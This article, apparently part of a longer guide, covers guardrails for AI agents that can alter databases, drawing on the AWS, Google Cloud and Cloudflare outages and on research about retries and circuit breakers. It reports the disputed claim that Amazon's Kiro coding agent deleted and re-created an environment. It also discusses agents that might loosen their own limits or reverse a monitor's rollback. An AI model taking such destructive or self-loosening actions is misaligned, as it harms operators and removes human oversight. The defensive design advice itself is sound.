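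These remedies help only with routes that someone has identified. To find the others, the shop can start from the orders table and list every account, token and service that can delete its rows, the whole database or the backups. It can also compare the database's log with the gateway's. If the database records 1,000 writes by the agent's account in a day and the gateway records 988, 12 writes took another route. This comparison works only if the agent has its own account.

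### The disputed Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether an agent caused an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in mid-December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper cited four unnamed people and reported a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the central claim that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper there had been two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an agent fix a problem without intervening.

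Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". However, The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that there was a second incident of some kind.

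Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in clearing it, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. But the two accounts may be compatible. Amazon's published reply doesn't mention whether Kiro deleted anything, and an agent can do more damage when an engineer's role has broader permissions than expected. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, so the engineer probably hadn't needed a colleague's approval. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database states that no approval was needed, though it is weaker evidence than Amazon's own statement. On either account, the role was too broad, and narrowing it would have helped whether a person or an agent was using it.

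### A policy check that crashed

A control that covers every route can still stop working. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 both involved components that agent guardrails also depend on, although no AI agent caused either outage.

Requests to Google Cloud's APIs pass through Service Control, a program that checks permissions, policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a quota check on 29 May and released it region by region. The gradual release didn't reveal a fault in the check, because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody had made one yet.

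On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blanks, so it crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had a switch that could turn off the faulty check, but took about 40 minutes from the start of the incident to apply it everywhere. In one large region, the restarting programs all contacted the policy database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery there took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's service status system, so customers waited about an hour for the first report.

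A team that protects a database with policy-as-code could make the same mistake by testing the policy engine carefully and then sending new rules to every gateway at once. Suppose the shop's policy reads its row cap from a settings file, and someone publishes the file without the cap. As with a missing row estimate, the Rego rule then never matches, and a delete of any size can pass. If the cap is null, the gateway blocks all work, because Rego ranks null below every number and so every row count exceeds the cap. Neither mistake crashes the engine, so a program should reject any settings file whose cap isn't a positive number.

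### A permission change that produced a faulty file

Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* how an attempt to improve access control took down much of Cloudflare's network. Engineers changed database permissions to apply limits to individual users more precisely. The change also let accounts see descriptions of additional tables, and one query began returning duplicate rows.

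That query produced a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, and every machine in the network reloaded the file every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features (the traits the detector uses to recognise bots). The faulty version exceeded the program's limit of 200, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, but the team took almost three more hours to stop the faulty files. Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack. They ended the main outage by stopping new files and restoring an older one.

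Some customers were on an older version of the routing software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real people. A guardrail can fail in the same way if it keeps running but returns wrong results.

Both outages started with changes that looked routine. A team that restricts an agent's database permissions might likewise expect the change only to make the system safer, but a pipeline that uses the same account could then produce a smaller table without reporting an error. Before restricting the account in production, the team should run the affected pipelines in staging with the new permissions and apply the usual row-count and schema tests to the results.

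### Failing open, closed or stale

Whether a check should fail closed (block) or fail open (allow) depends partly on how often it is unavailable. Suppose a mandatory check is available 99.9% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the check is unavailable for:

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

If the check fails closed, it can block work for about 43 minutes a month. If each action has to pass three such checks and they fail at different times, the total is about 130 minutes. A backup copy of the check would help if a machine broke, but not with a fault like Google's, where the same bad policy crashed the program everywhere.

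The better choice depends on what an unchecked action could cost. Suppose the shop's 10,000 tasks, 10 of them harmful, are spread evenly over a month. About 10 tasks then arrive while the check is unavailable, and on average 0.01 of them would do harm. This table gives the expected monthly loss at the same costs as before, including $5 for each blocked task, and assumes that a working check would catch every harmful task:

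| When the check is unavailable | Each harmful task costs $20,000 | Each harmful task costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | $50 | $50 |
| Fail open | $200 | $5 |

Failing open is therefore more reasonable when undo is reliable and limits the damage from harmful actions. But these actions may be more common during an outage, because agents may be trying to repair the same fault that disabled the check.

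A gateway can also let reads through and hold deletes. Google promised to make Service Control fail open, which makes sense for a service whose customers lose business whenever requests stop. Failing open would be a poor general rule for agents, because work such as cleaning up duplicate orders can usually wait 43 minutes.

Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had adopted a third option, failing stale, in which a system keeps using the last configuration that worked. The system fails open or closed only when no earlier version is available. This approach suits policies well, but an old policy lacks any rules added since, so the team should limit how long a gateway may use one.

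Failing open also leaves a system vulnerable to the next change. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces Google's account of a July 2025 network fault. The network initially failed open as designed, with no effect on customers. Eleven minutes later, a change in the network's layout sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data. A team whose gateway is failing open should postpone other changes until the gateway recovers.

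### Outages that outlast their cause

When a database or policy service responds slowly, the programs that call it often resend their requests. This helps with a brief fault but makes an overload worse. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as one in which a temporary failure has effects that persist after the original condition has gone.

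Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, demonstrate this with a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If a client gets no answer, it repeats the request every four steps. Simplified arithmetic shows why the size of a surge matters:

| | Small surge | Large surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests during the surge | 50 a step for 4 steps | 70 a step for 5 steps |
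| Queue when it ends | 60 | At least 175 |
| Wait for a new request | Under 2 steps | About 5 steps |
| Requests per step afterwards | 30 | At least 60 once repeats arrive |
| Result | The queue clears in 12 steps | The queue keeps growing |

After the large surge, customers go back to sending only 30 new requests a step, but clients resend each one before the server can answer it. The server therefore spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that such failures arise when components that are stable on their own destabilise each other. Here, the server can break the cycle by answering new requests before repeated ones.

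Automatic rollback could create a similar cycle if an agent keeps remaking a change that a monitor keeps reversing. To prevent this, the rollback program should also open the agent's circuit breaker and keep it open until a person resolves the conflict.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly, for example by rejecting some requests. The study used failures serious enough to have public reports, so milder ones may be shorter. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by employees of a large cloud provider, describes these failures as rare and says that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

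Retries also multiply when several layers of software repeat the same request. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes five layers that each try three times, which could send a failing database 3⁵, or 243, times its usual load. An agent that also tries three times would raise the figure to 729.

These are worst cases. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services and found that retries increased the load by only 18% to 34%, mainly because full queues rejected the excess. Even that did harm. In one scenario, the failure rate of two services rose from 10% to 70%:

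| Strategy | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No retries | 65.4% |
| Up to three retries, with growing delays | 55.1% |
| The same retries with a circuit breaker | 63.7% |
| Retries limited by a budget that adapts to failures | 64.4% |

When more services failed at once, ordinary retries cut the success rate from 55.4% to 41.5%. The circuit breaker removed most of the harm in the scenario above, but neither it nor the adaptive budget did better than not retrying. The simulation used only one arrangement of services and long-lasting failures, so retries may still help with a fault that clears in a second.

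### When a circuit breaker makes things worse

A circuit breaker can prolong an outage by refusing calls after the database has recovered. Amazon Builders' Library warns that breakers are difficult to test and can add significantly to recovery time. arc42's *Circuit Breaker* adds that a breaker can stay open for a long time without alerting anyone.

*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes another problem, which arises when a database splits its data across several machines. Suppose the shop stores its orders on three machines that receive equal traffic. If one machine goes down, a third of requests fail. A breaker set to open when 30% of requests fail would block the other two-thirds as well, while one set at 50% would not open. A separate breaker for each machine would solve this, but the gateway would need to know which machine holds each order.

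That criticism applies less to a breaker that protects data from an agent. If an agent has deleted the wrong orders in one region, its definition of a duplicate is probably wrong everywhere, so the breaker should stop all of the agent's deletes. The checkout should have a separate breaker so customers can keep placing orders.

Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket rather than a circuit breaker. Each retry uses a token, and new tokens are added at a fixed rate. With 100 tokens and five new ones a second, a gateway allows 100 immediate retries and then five a second, however many agents are waiting. *RetryGuard* (2025) argues that such limits are ineffective when failures persist, and instead stops retries while still allowing first attempts.

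Programs should also wait a random time before retrying. Otherwise, they may all return at once, as Service Control did. The practice seems rare. Mehan and Saluja found that only one of 113 production retry settings from open-source Python projects randomised the delay.

### Testing and changing the controls

Both companies decided to release configuration gradually, as they already did with software. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases each configuration change in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverts the change if there is a problem. Cloudflare says the file behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is the company's own assessment, but it follows from how Snapstone works, because a file that crashes the software is easy to detect.

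A canary for agent rules needs more deliberate tests. Suppose the shop has 20 gateways and sends a new policy to one of them. If that gateway normally denies 2% of requests, a null row cap would be obvious quickly because the rate would rise to 100%. Normal traffic might not reveal a missing cap, so the team should also send the gateway a test request estimated at 420,000 rows and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

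Gradual release also delays urgent rules. Cloudflare's second outage, in December 2025, began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. A team can shorten the stages in an emergency, because even a few minutes on one gateway would reveal a rule that crashes the engine or blocks everything.

Some faults appear only when people try to use the recovery tools. During Cloudflare's outages, its security systems blocked staff from tools they needed for repairs, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the failed network. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised emergency procedures in a drill in April 2026.

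The shop could run a smaller drill on a test copy. An engineer would stop the policy engine, confirm that the gateway holds deletes and raises an alert, and then restore the orders table using an account that the agent can't reach. The drill should also include emergency access and time each step. Emergency access is another route to the data, so it should be limited to named people, expire quickly and leave a record outside the system under repair.

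Finally, a second person should approve any change to the rules, the monitoring or the backup locks. This would stop an agent from loosening its own limits, but it might not have prevented either outage, because a reviewer could easily have approved the permission change at Cloudflare. Changes therefore need gradual release as well as review. The approval also has to come from an account that no agent can use. At some organisations in Baron's survey, agents operate under a human user's identity, so a colleague's name on an approval may not prove that the colleague gave it.
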